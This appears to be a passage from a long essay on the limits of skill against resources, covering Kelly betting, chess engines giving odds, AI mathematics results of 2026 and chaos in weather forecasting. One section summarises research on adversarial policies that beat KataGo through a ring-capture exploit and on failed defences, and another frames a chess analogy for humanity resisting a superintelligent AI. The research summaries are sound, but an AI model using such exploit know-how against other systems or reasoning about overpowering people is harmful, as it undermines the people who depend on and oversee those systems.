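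The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs devised in the 1950s, gives the share of a bettor's money to stake on each bet to make it grow fastest over time. For an even-money bet the share is 2p − 1, or 20% for this coin. A player with $25 should bet $5 on heads, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. The table shows what would happen without the cap if 300 flips produced exactly the expected 180 heads and 120 tails.

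| Share staked on heads each time | $25 becomes |
|---|---|
| 10% | about $2,300 |
| 20% | about $10,500 |
| 40% | about $12 |
| 50% | less than one cent |
| 100% | nothing |

The coin is equally favourable in every row. Staking half loses money because a win followed by a loss turns $100 into $150 and then $75, and getting heads 60% of the time isn't enough to make up for it. Staking everything gives the highest expected value, but only because of the tiny chance that every flip lands heads.

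Haghani and Dewey calculated that a player who bet between 10% and 20% of their balance on each flip would have had about a 95% chance of reaching the cap. Only 21% of the players reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen players bet their entire balance on one flip, and 41 bet on tails at least once. Many of them knew the odds but still lost their advantage because of the size of their bets.

A gambler can choose to bet less, but a country fighting for its survival often can't risk less. If each round carries a 1% chance of a loss that ends the contest, a side has less than a 7% chance of lasting the 270 rounds that a 55% edge requires. A mathematician, by contrast, can fail at a proof hundreds of times and needs to succeed only once.

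## Limits to perfect play, and how far skill makes up for fewer resources

Two adults who make no mistakes will draw every game of tic-tac-toe, and no machine, however intelligent, could do better against either of them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that AI can vastly surpass people only at tasks with plenty of headroom, which is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible one.

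A task can leave little room for more skill to help because people already do it nearly perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because they already get most of the value from it. Grace's example of the second case is the fork, which designers still improve slightly but which may be 95% as good as a fork can be. More skill can also fail to help because the task is too hard, as with the problems in Gwern's essay whose difficulty grows quickly with their size, or because chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict.

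Grace expects a lot of room for improvement where slow thinking delays the work, or where people use clumsy methods, such as doing sums in their heads when they can hold only a few digits at once. Contests are a special case because a lead over an opponent stays valuable however good both sides become. Improving therefore stays worthwhile, but the prize for winning doesn't grow. A machine that beats every human at chess still gets one point per game, as a human champion would.

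### Felten's argument from chess

In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) and an earlier post in the same series, the computer scientist Ed Felten used decades of chess program ratings to argue that computing power brings diminishing returns. For more than thirty years, computing power doubled about every 18 months and algorithms improved at a similar pace, but the best programs' Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line, by about 50 points a year.

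Felten was arguing against the "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a machine cleverer than people would design a still cleverer one, and so on. In the earlier Princeton CITP post, Felten asks what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess. If the speed of progress rose only with the logarithm of the machine's intelligence, intelligence would grow roughly as T log T over time T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds this plausible but doesn't claim to know it. The philosopher David Thorstad later made a similar case, according to the *Summary* of *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. Thorstad cites a 2022 finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go and protein folding.

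Some of Felten's readers replied that the straight line depends on the scale. Elo predicts scores from the difference between two ratings, but one could instead raise 10 to the power of each rating divided by 400 and predict scores from the ratio of the results. Felten calls this kind of scale ExpElo. It makes the same predictions, but a gain of 50 Elo points a year becomes exponential growth of about 33% a year. Felten prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's classes of player are evenly spaced, 200 points apart. The commenter Sami Liedes objected that we can only put players in order of ability, so any numbers we attach to that order are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess.

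By Felten's figures, programs gained about 75 rating points in the 18 months that computing power took to double, so a new program could expect to score about 61% against its predecessor from 18 months before. Later doublings improved the odds by about as much as earlier ones had. The return was steady for someone who wanted to beat the previous program but poor for whoever bought the computers, because each step needed twice as much computing power as the last.

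Felten also expected the line to flatten, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a player errs on 1% of moves and a game lasts 50 moves. The player then averages one mistake every two games, so at least half the games contain none. Those games are draws against a perfect opponent, so the player scores at least 25% of the points. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores 25% is about 190 points weaker than the opponent, so a perfect player's rating can't be much more than 190 points higher. Felten used Ken Regan's research on how often programs err to estimate the perfect player's rating at around 3600. The program Stockfish was then rated about 3400, and Felten forecast that progress would level off within a few years.

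The best engines have not all reached that ceiling. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) discusses the April 2026 final of a leading engine championship, which ended 59–41. Engine matches usually have each side play every opening once as White and once as Black, so two perfect players would tie. The score implies a gap of about 63 Elo points, and the loser was at least that far from perfect play. A gap that small is still compatible with Felten's forecast, and it gives little indication of how much the winner could still improve.

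### An amateur against Stockfish

Chess ratings have no natural unit, but odds games can measure a skill gap in pieces. The stronger side starts with fewer pieces, so the result shows how much material its extra skill can replace.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 when the engine started with fewer pieces. titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549, which would give titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning with equal pieces. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won two of the first four games and lost the other two. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal got a draw, and titotal needed about 30 more games to get a win. Without a knight, it won every game.

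titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, a full set without the king is worth 39. Without its queen Stockfish has 30, so the human starts with 30% more. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 to 18, and the human has 50% more. The position is also simpler, with fewer pieces left to set traps.

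The extra rook helped titotal much less than you would expect from its 5-point value. A rook starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game, so titotal was effectively playing the opening against Stockfish with equal forces. By the time titotal could use the extra rook, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting a superintelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details hardly matter because the amateur will lose. titotal's reply is that an amateur with an extra queen can beat even Stockfish, so a large enough difference in resources can defeat any difference in intelligence. titotal doesn't claim to know what the equivalent of a queen would be outside chess. It would have to be far more than 30% more people, since generals have won battles against much larger armies,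 and secrets, new technology and betrayal all give the cleverer side more to work with than a chessboard does.

Gwern objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine to test. Its developers hadn't trained it to start without a queen, a position it would never reach through its own play, while the human could play more or less as usual. The experiment therefore gives only a lower bound on how well an engine can play at queen odds, just as an engine built for ordinary games gives only a lower bound for correspondence chess.

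### Engines trained to give odds

Later work on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing itself, proved Gwern right. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the project first used a setting called Contempt, which makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. Volunteers then trained neural networks for particular handicaps, and these were much stronger than Contempt alone. In the training games described in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), Leela started without one of its knights against an engine that imitated strong human players.

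Leela's search also had to change. An ordinary engine looks for moves that hold up against the best replies. When the engine starts without its queen, strong enough replies defeat every move, so a deeper search can lead it away from its best practical chances. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured this in queen-odds games against a fixed opponent, using the number of nodes, or positions, the engine searched before each move.

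| Nodes searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Joshi's search-contempt method explores the opponent's replies normally for a limited number of visits, then fixes how often each reply comes up. After that, more computation improves Leela's own moves but not the imagined opponent's. The method gained Leela's online bots about 150 Elo points against humans. titotal had guessed that a human grandmaster might give odds better than an engine, because a grandmaster can choose traps that suit the opponent. Search-contempt gives an engine some of that ability.

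The amount of missing material that an engine's skill can make up for has grown a lot. Komodo Dragon, an earlier engine, played three matches against grandmasters without one of its knights, winning 3 games, drawing 8 and losing 10. Marcogio9 reports that the specialised Leela won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, in an unofficial match with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move. The change was larger at queen odds, where the engine starts without its queen. titotal, rated about 1100, won nearly every game against Stockfish at these odds, but Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* estimates that a human needs to be near international master level, or about 2400, to break even with Leela's queen-odds bot in blitz. The short time limits of blitz explain some of that difference, but hardly all of it.

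### Slow games and blitz

Grandmasters do much better when they have time to think. In a slow match against Leela in January 2025, Joel Benjamin started with an extra knight and won two games, lost one and drew five, according to the result quoted by Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. In the same discussion, grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps to run the Leela bots, reports that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8½–½ at the same odds a day later in blitz, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move.

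The best test at slow time limits took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Nineteen strong players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on one home computer. In 31 of the 38 games, it started without a rook. It won 18 of those games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, the score expected of a player rated 2321 with all their pieces. Against the titled players, it won 9, drew 5 and lost 3, which corresponds to a rating of 2417.

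No human won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess, which hosted the games, and some lost with 90% to 92%. Leela Chess Zero concludes that winning with an extra rook takes near-perfect play, but 97% is less demanding than it sounds. Lichess bases accuracy on how much each move reduces a player's winning chances, so someone who stays far ahead scores highly even with moves that are not the best. The results may also understate or overstate Leela's disadvantage. Many of the humans were aged 12 to 23 and had probably improved faster than their ratings, while Leela often allowed early draws by repetition that it might have avoided.

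In blitz, the same rook-odds bot won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50 between a major upgrade in February 2025 and the Jerusalem event. Their average rating was 2714, and Leela's results were those of a player rated 2909. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight, then another 9½–4½ with an extra rook. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

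The table gives the approximate human rating at which each match would be even. The slow-game figures are Leela Chess Zero's estimates, and the blitz figures are implied by Leela's results.

| Leela gives | Time for each human | Even match at about |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 2600 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 2400 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 2000 |
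| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 2900 |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 2600 |

The estimate for two knights is the weakest, because it rests partly on a guess about how adults would have done. In Jerusalem, Leela won one game at two-knight odds, drew three and lost one, mostly against young players whose real strength was uncertain. It also won both of its slow games at knight odds, one of them against the highest-rated player there.

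At rook odds against Leela, more time to think was worth nearly 600 rating points to the humans. The usual estimate for the difference in quality between slow games and blitz is about 500. Leela moved quickly at both time controls, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if it also had more time.

### How large a handicap is enough

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could win a 30-game blitz match against a Leela that had given up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that nobody came close at three minutes a game. Leela had scored over 86% after 300 games, so Kaufman added one second a move. Several grandmasters and nine international masters tried at the new time limit, and only Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, succeeded. Xiong lost more games than he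 won on the first day but finished with a score of 20–14. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25–32. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which helps explain why one extra second a move mattered. Kaufman then announced a second challenge in which Leela would give up two knights.

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, a discussion with Kaufman, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) doubts that the results prove much, because players blunder too easily in blitz, and asks for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman accepts that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in slow games, but replies that titled players rarely play them for small prizes and that cheating in them is harder to detect. The challenge is therefore good evidence of how well Leela exploits hurried experts, but much weaker evidence that skill can make up for being down most of a queen.

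The chess engine Leela can still lose if its handicap is large enough. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects online games in which Leela gave up as much as its queen and both rooks. One commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games, beat Leela without its bishops and knights after about nine attempts. The commenter had read some chess books as a child and knew to keep pieces protected and exchange them when ahead. Once Leela had only a couple of pieces left, there were few enough possible moves for the commenter to check each one for danger.

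The post also gives reasons such records make Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting, while people who keep losing stay interested. Many players also copy Leela's fast pace, although they have time to think.

### Handicap stones and perfect players

Go has a finer system of handicaps than chess. The weaker player puts between two and nine stones on the board before the stronger player's first move, and among amateurs each stone makes up for roughly one rank. The board has 361 points, so a stone is a smaller part of the game than a knight is in chess. Gwern predicted that an early lead would protect a weak player less in Go than in chess, because the larger board and longer game give the stronger player more chances to recover.

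Even a perfect player can only give a handicap as large as the number of points the opponent loses through mistakes, so the possible handicap shrinks towards zero as the opponent nears perfection. Suppose each stone is worth 14 points of territory. If the opponent's mistakes lose 42 points a game, three stones make the game even. If the opponent improves and loses only 14 points, one stone is enough. A perfect player can't give even one stone to someone who makes no mistakes, because there are no lost points to offset it.

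In chess, too, an extra piece is worth more to stronger players, who are less likely to lose it. titotal quotes Kaufman's experience that an extra knight makes up for a gap of about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is around international master level. The figure is about 600 when a player rated 2400 faces one rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for average eight-year-olds, who soon blunder a piece anyway. This is why titotal's father could play without a queen and still beat titotal as a child, while Stockfish couldn't do the same against titotal as an adult.

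Games between chess engines show a different pattern. Hintze, in *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, had Stockfish play itself at 20 search depths, with 21 choices of which pieces to remove, if any. Versions that looked only a few moves ahead generally lost more Elo points from a missing piece than versions that looked further. Hintze suggests that this is partly because the deeper versions draw more often, even with fewer pieces. A shallow engine may miss a long plan but, unlike a child, rarely overlooks an attack on a knight, so Kaufman's figures are probably the better guide to human games.

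Perfect play, in the usual sense, doesn't determine which moves a chess player giving odds should choose. When a player is a rook down, every move normally loses against a perfect opponent, so the best move depends on which mistakes the actual opponent is likely to make. An engine can therefore have almost no room to improve in ordinary chess but a lot in odds games. The Leela Chess Zero team expects its odds bots to keep improving much faster than engines can in standard chess.

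### Beating superhuman Go programs by playing badly

Exploiting a particular opponent's mistakes can also work against a much stronger player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine. Most Go programs learn by playing themselves, but this one played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies when searching ahead. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the program learned to win more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of it.

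Human amateurs can beat the attacking program, but it defeats KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones that KataGo fails to protect in time. Searching further ahead helps surprisingly little, as KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million positions a move. Human experts have learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other superhuman programs that are vulnerable to it.

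KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so no set of Elo ratings could predict these results. KataGo is very strong against opponents who don't play like the attacker, and its high average strength comes from those games.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added positions from the ring attack to its training, after which the original attacker never won. Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further and brought its win rate back to 92%, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence. They also found an unrelated trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

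The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when the final KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move, far more than it needs to be superhuman. A separate attacker, not trained in the earlier rounds, won 81% of games when KataGo searched fewer positions, after less than 5% as much training as KataGo had received.

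For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. It also lost to ring attacks, so the network's design is probably not the cause. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots. Human beginners can learn to deal with the ring after a short explanation, but programs that had trained on many examples still failed when the ring's size or surroundings changed.

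The attackers had an advantage over ordinary rivals because they could practise for as long as they liked against a program that didn't learn from its defeats. A strong human who lost to the same trick twice would probably start looking for it. Nobody has eliminated KataGo's weaknesses, but the defences did make attacks harder, especially when it searched deeply.

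## Problems whose answers can be checked: mathematics

A mathematician faces no opponent who adapts, unlike the Go program KataGo, which lost to programs that could practise against it until they found a weakness. No part of the problem is hidden the way cards are in poker. A failed attempt usually wastes only time and money, and mathematicians can recognise a correct proof once someone finds it.

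Results in mathematics also last. The blogger djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that professional Go players can keep competing with each other however strong machines become. But mathematics is cumulative, so nobody needs to prove a theorem twice, and later work can build on it.

### Retries and a reliable checker

Suppose a solver has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. If p is the chance per attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

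1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt at a proof independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. But the solver benefits only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded. On average, 500 attempts produce five correct proofs and 495 wrong ones, so one picked at random has a 1% chance of being right, the same as a single unchecked attempt.

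| Chance per attempt | Chance of success in 500 checked attempts | Attempts needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | about 46,000 |
| 0.1% | 39% | about 4,600 |
| 1% | 99.3% | about 460 |
| 10% | almost 100% | 44 |

Raising the chance of solving a problem from 0.01% to 1% per attempt would hardly matter to someone with one attempt, who would almost certainly fail either way. If they could make 500 attempts and check each one, the same improvement would turn a likely failure into near-certain success.

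The checker has to be extremely reliable for this to work. If it wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs, then 500 attempts at a 1% success rate yield about five good proofs and five bad ones that it accepts, so an accepted proof is right only half the time. If the solver's success rate is 0.01%, an accepted proof is right about 1% of the time. More attempts don't improve these odds, because accepted good and bad proofs increase in the same proportion.

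Human referees also let errors through, but this seems to have done little damage. Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, observes that flawed proofs of true claims appear to be much more common than false claims. Mathematicians probably have other good reasons to believe most results before they try to prove them. A machine that tries hundreds of times to prove a statement, and hundreds more to disprove it, has less of this protection against accepting a false result.

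Expert checking is also slow. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, by Johnson, describes a June 2026 meeting at Harvard where 30 mathematicians graded AI answers for a project called First Proof. Seven of the ten problems received a passing grade across four AI systems. Nobody could run thousands of retries if each batch needed a meeting like that.

### What Lean does

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

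The test doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that a reader who distrusts an AI company can run the test independently. That reader needs to trust only the kernel and the statement of the theorem. Translating a long argument into Lean used to take experts months or years, so it was a poor way to sort through many attempts. AI systems can now do much of that work.

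### The results of 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published results that an early version of its Astra model had found on ten problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens (the units of text a model processes) in total. The model then wrote a Lean proof for each result.

A much larger effort solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of AI agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force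 acts on the fluid.

OpenAI first set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. It asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to disprove it, so that a wrong guess wouldn't waste the whole effort. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that its agents could solve Navier–Stokes, so it moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result. It also collected useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others.

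The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. They found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Retries on this scale are expensive, but a failed attempt doesn't prevent another.

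The credit dispute makes it harder to say how much of the achievement was the machine's. OpenAI started its work after hearing a rumour about work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

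Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems on 6 October. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Almost all the results came from one agent working from one prompt, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

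*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down OpenAI's results on 372 problems. OpenAI describes 63% of the problems as fully solved and reports solutions to special cases of another 27%. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. They put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of errors and repaired 14 others.

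One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture. Many optimisation problems are too hard to solve exactly, so computer scientists settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that, for a large family of these problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, which almost certainly means that no fast method can do it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper horribly written and almost impossible to read without AI help, but also saw in it a completely new and bizarre construction. The proof has a Lean certificate, although the day after the release no human seemed to have understood it yet.

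The Riemann hypothesis was solved in stages. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. OpenAI's agents had tried the problem in September, along with the other Millennium problems, without solving it. The October release includes a 199-page proof that no zeros lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Earlier mathematicians had ruled them out only in a narrowing sliver at each edge.

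On 20 November, Alpöge announced a full proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

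Human skill still contributed to the Riemann proof. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded that AI had probably sped up mathematics but that the effect was hard to measure. By December, djbinder had counted 32 problems resolved within six months among the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. That is more than the total from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

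Mathematicians were interested in these problems long before AI could solve them, so the count is harder to inflate than one based on problems a company picks for itself. The count also gives little support to the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier to search for than general proofs. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the October release.

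### Steep returns or thresholds

Most of the 4,000 problems in OpenAI's October effort remained unsolved. The model made some progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test on 68 of the many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each AI system had $300 to spend per problem and had to give its answer in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

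Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test partly because companies announce successes and seldom mention failures. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) raised the same concern about OpenAI's ten results in August, which the company announced without saying how many problems the model had failed to solve. A benchmark with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget avoids this omission, but two successes are too few to measure how quickly returns rise.

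A low success rate is compatible with steep returns if each problem has a threshold. Suppose each problem has an Elo rating, like a chess opponent, and the Elo formula predicts a solver's chance of success on one attempt. A solver would succeed about once in 720 attempts on a problem rated 1,140 points above them. With 500 independent attempts and a reliable checker, they would have roughly an even chance of solving it. Ten times as many attempts would give the same chance on problems about 400 points harder, and so would a 400-point gain in skill with no extra attempts.

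For any one problem, returns to skill are flat while the problem is far out of reach, steep near the threshold, and flat again once the solver is almost certain to succeed. The return for mathematics as a whole depends on how many problems lie just beyond the solver's current ability. Many famous problems were evidently just beyond the models' ability in the second half of 2026, so a moderate improvement in the models could produce a rush of results.

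Good open problems may run out. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns that AI is using them up, and compares the situation to a country surrounded by ocean that runs short of drinking water. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most are either too easy or too far beyond known techniques to teach anyone much. The number of famous problems solved each year could therefore fall even as AI improves.

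Retries also help less when attempts fail for the same reason. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of making progress on any given problem, 25 attempts per problem would bring progress on about nine-tenths of the 4,000. If instead 372 problems were within the model's ability and the rest needed ideas it couldn't find, repeating the same prompt would achieve nothing. The real situation is probably between these two cases. In the Navier–Stokes effort, the successful group had both the result for fluids without viscosity and ideas from other groups, which suggests that later attempts are more valuable when they can use what earlier ones discovered.

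Some limits would remain for any solver. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A more intelligent machine could settle more of these equations, but no method could settle all of them.

### Proving the wrong theorem

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file. Someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended, and small conventions can change its meaning. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it gives 0 instead of a negative result, so 2 − 5 is 0, and the equation (n − 1) + 1 = n is false when n is 0. A translation that overlooks such a convention could turn a famous conjecture into a statement that is trivial to prove or disprove.

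Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This is less worrying for the best-known results. The formal statement of the partial Riemann result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. An expert can read it without working through the 199-page argument.

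Obscure problems are riskier because fewer people know what the question was. Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom, who maintains the main list of Erdős problems, had to work out the most sensible version of each. Most open problems have no formal statement. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, of which 1,939, or about 3%, were already in Lean. Someone has to state the rest formally before a machine can reliably check an answer.

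### Wei's rule

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed the "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the results are to verify. Wei concludes that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The reasoning is that during training a model tries a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Training with a good checker therefore makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and the checker later makes retries worthwhile.

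Wei judges a task by whether people agree on what a good answer is, whether checking takes seconds, and whether a computer can check many answers at once. The score should also track quality closely and ideally rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Proofs in Lean do well on every criterion except ranking, because a nearly correct proof fails just as a hopeless one does.

Mauboussin's skill–luck continuum would also place mathematics near the skill end, so success there doesn't show whether the continuum or Wei's rule better predicts AI progress. Poker is a better test, and its results fit Wei's rule better. Poker is more than half luck by the chess-with-coin-tosses test, yet Libratus and Pluribus beat leading professionals. A program can play enormous numbers of hands against itself and count the chips, so play is easy to check in bulk even though a single hand is weak evidence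 of skill.

Besides the Lean version of the Riemann proof, Alpöge tried to produce one that people could read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that this version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Clear explanation takes skill and involves little luck, so the continuum gives no reason to expect AI to be so much worse at it than at formal proof. Wei's rule does, because no program can certify that an explanation is clear. The proof may instead be too long for any readable account, but Moshkovitz's complaint about the Unique Games paper also supports the explanation from Wei's rule.

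Wei's rule still needs something like the continuum. A computer can check a million roulette bets in a second, but there is nothing to learn from them, and roulette would be a counterexample if the rule didn't also require that a task be solvable. The rule is also a poor guide to timing. Lean has existed since 2013, and the Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years, so checkable answers alone can't explain why so many problems were solved in 2026.

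The rule also doesn't predict how much a solved problem is worth. Finding software flaws also has a fairly clear check, because a tester can run an attack and see whether it works. *How much has discovery accelerated?* found that AI accounted for most of the extra flaws disclosed in 2026 in two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, but for only a small share of the increase at Firefox and Microsoft. Records of flaws that attackers exploit grew much more slowly than records of known flaws.

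The gap between discovery and use may be even wider in mathematics. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expects some once people understand the ideas. Theorems can sometimes bring power more directly, notably in cryptography, but once a proof is published, its discoverer's rivals have it too.

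## Limits to prediction: weather and world events

A mathematician who is stuck can keep working on the same problem, because the answer doesn't change. Forecasters have to commit to a prediction before the event, using whatever they can measure by then. In some systems, even tiny errors in those measurements soon grow large enough to ruin the forecast.

### Why precision buys so little time

In the early 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that two runs of a simple weather model could start almost identically and soon have nothing in common. Systems like this are chaotic, which means that small differences grow exponentially. If the starting error is e₀ and errors double every d days, the error after t days is

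e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some level E. Solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

t = d × log₂(E / e₀)

The horizon therefore grows only with the logarithm of precision. If errors double every two days, making the starting measurement ten times more precise adds 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6, days to the horizon. In the table, today's measurements are assumed to allow useful forecasts for ten days.

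| Starting error compared with today's | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| The same | 10 days |
| One tenth | 16.6 days |
| One hundredth | 23.3 days |
| One thousandth | 29.9 days |

A 60-day forecast would need measurements about 34 million times as precise. A cleverer forecaster can get more information from the same measurements and model the weather more accurately, but neither changes how fast the atmosphere magnifies an error.

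The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. Lorenz argued in 1969 that smaller errors grow faster, since a gust inside a thundercloud changes within minutes while a large storm system takes days. Suppose that halving the starting error extends the forecast by two days, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. The total gain would never exceed four days, however many times the forecaster halved the error, and no amount of intelligence would overcome that limit.

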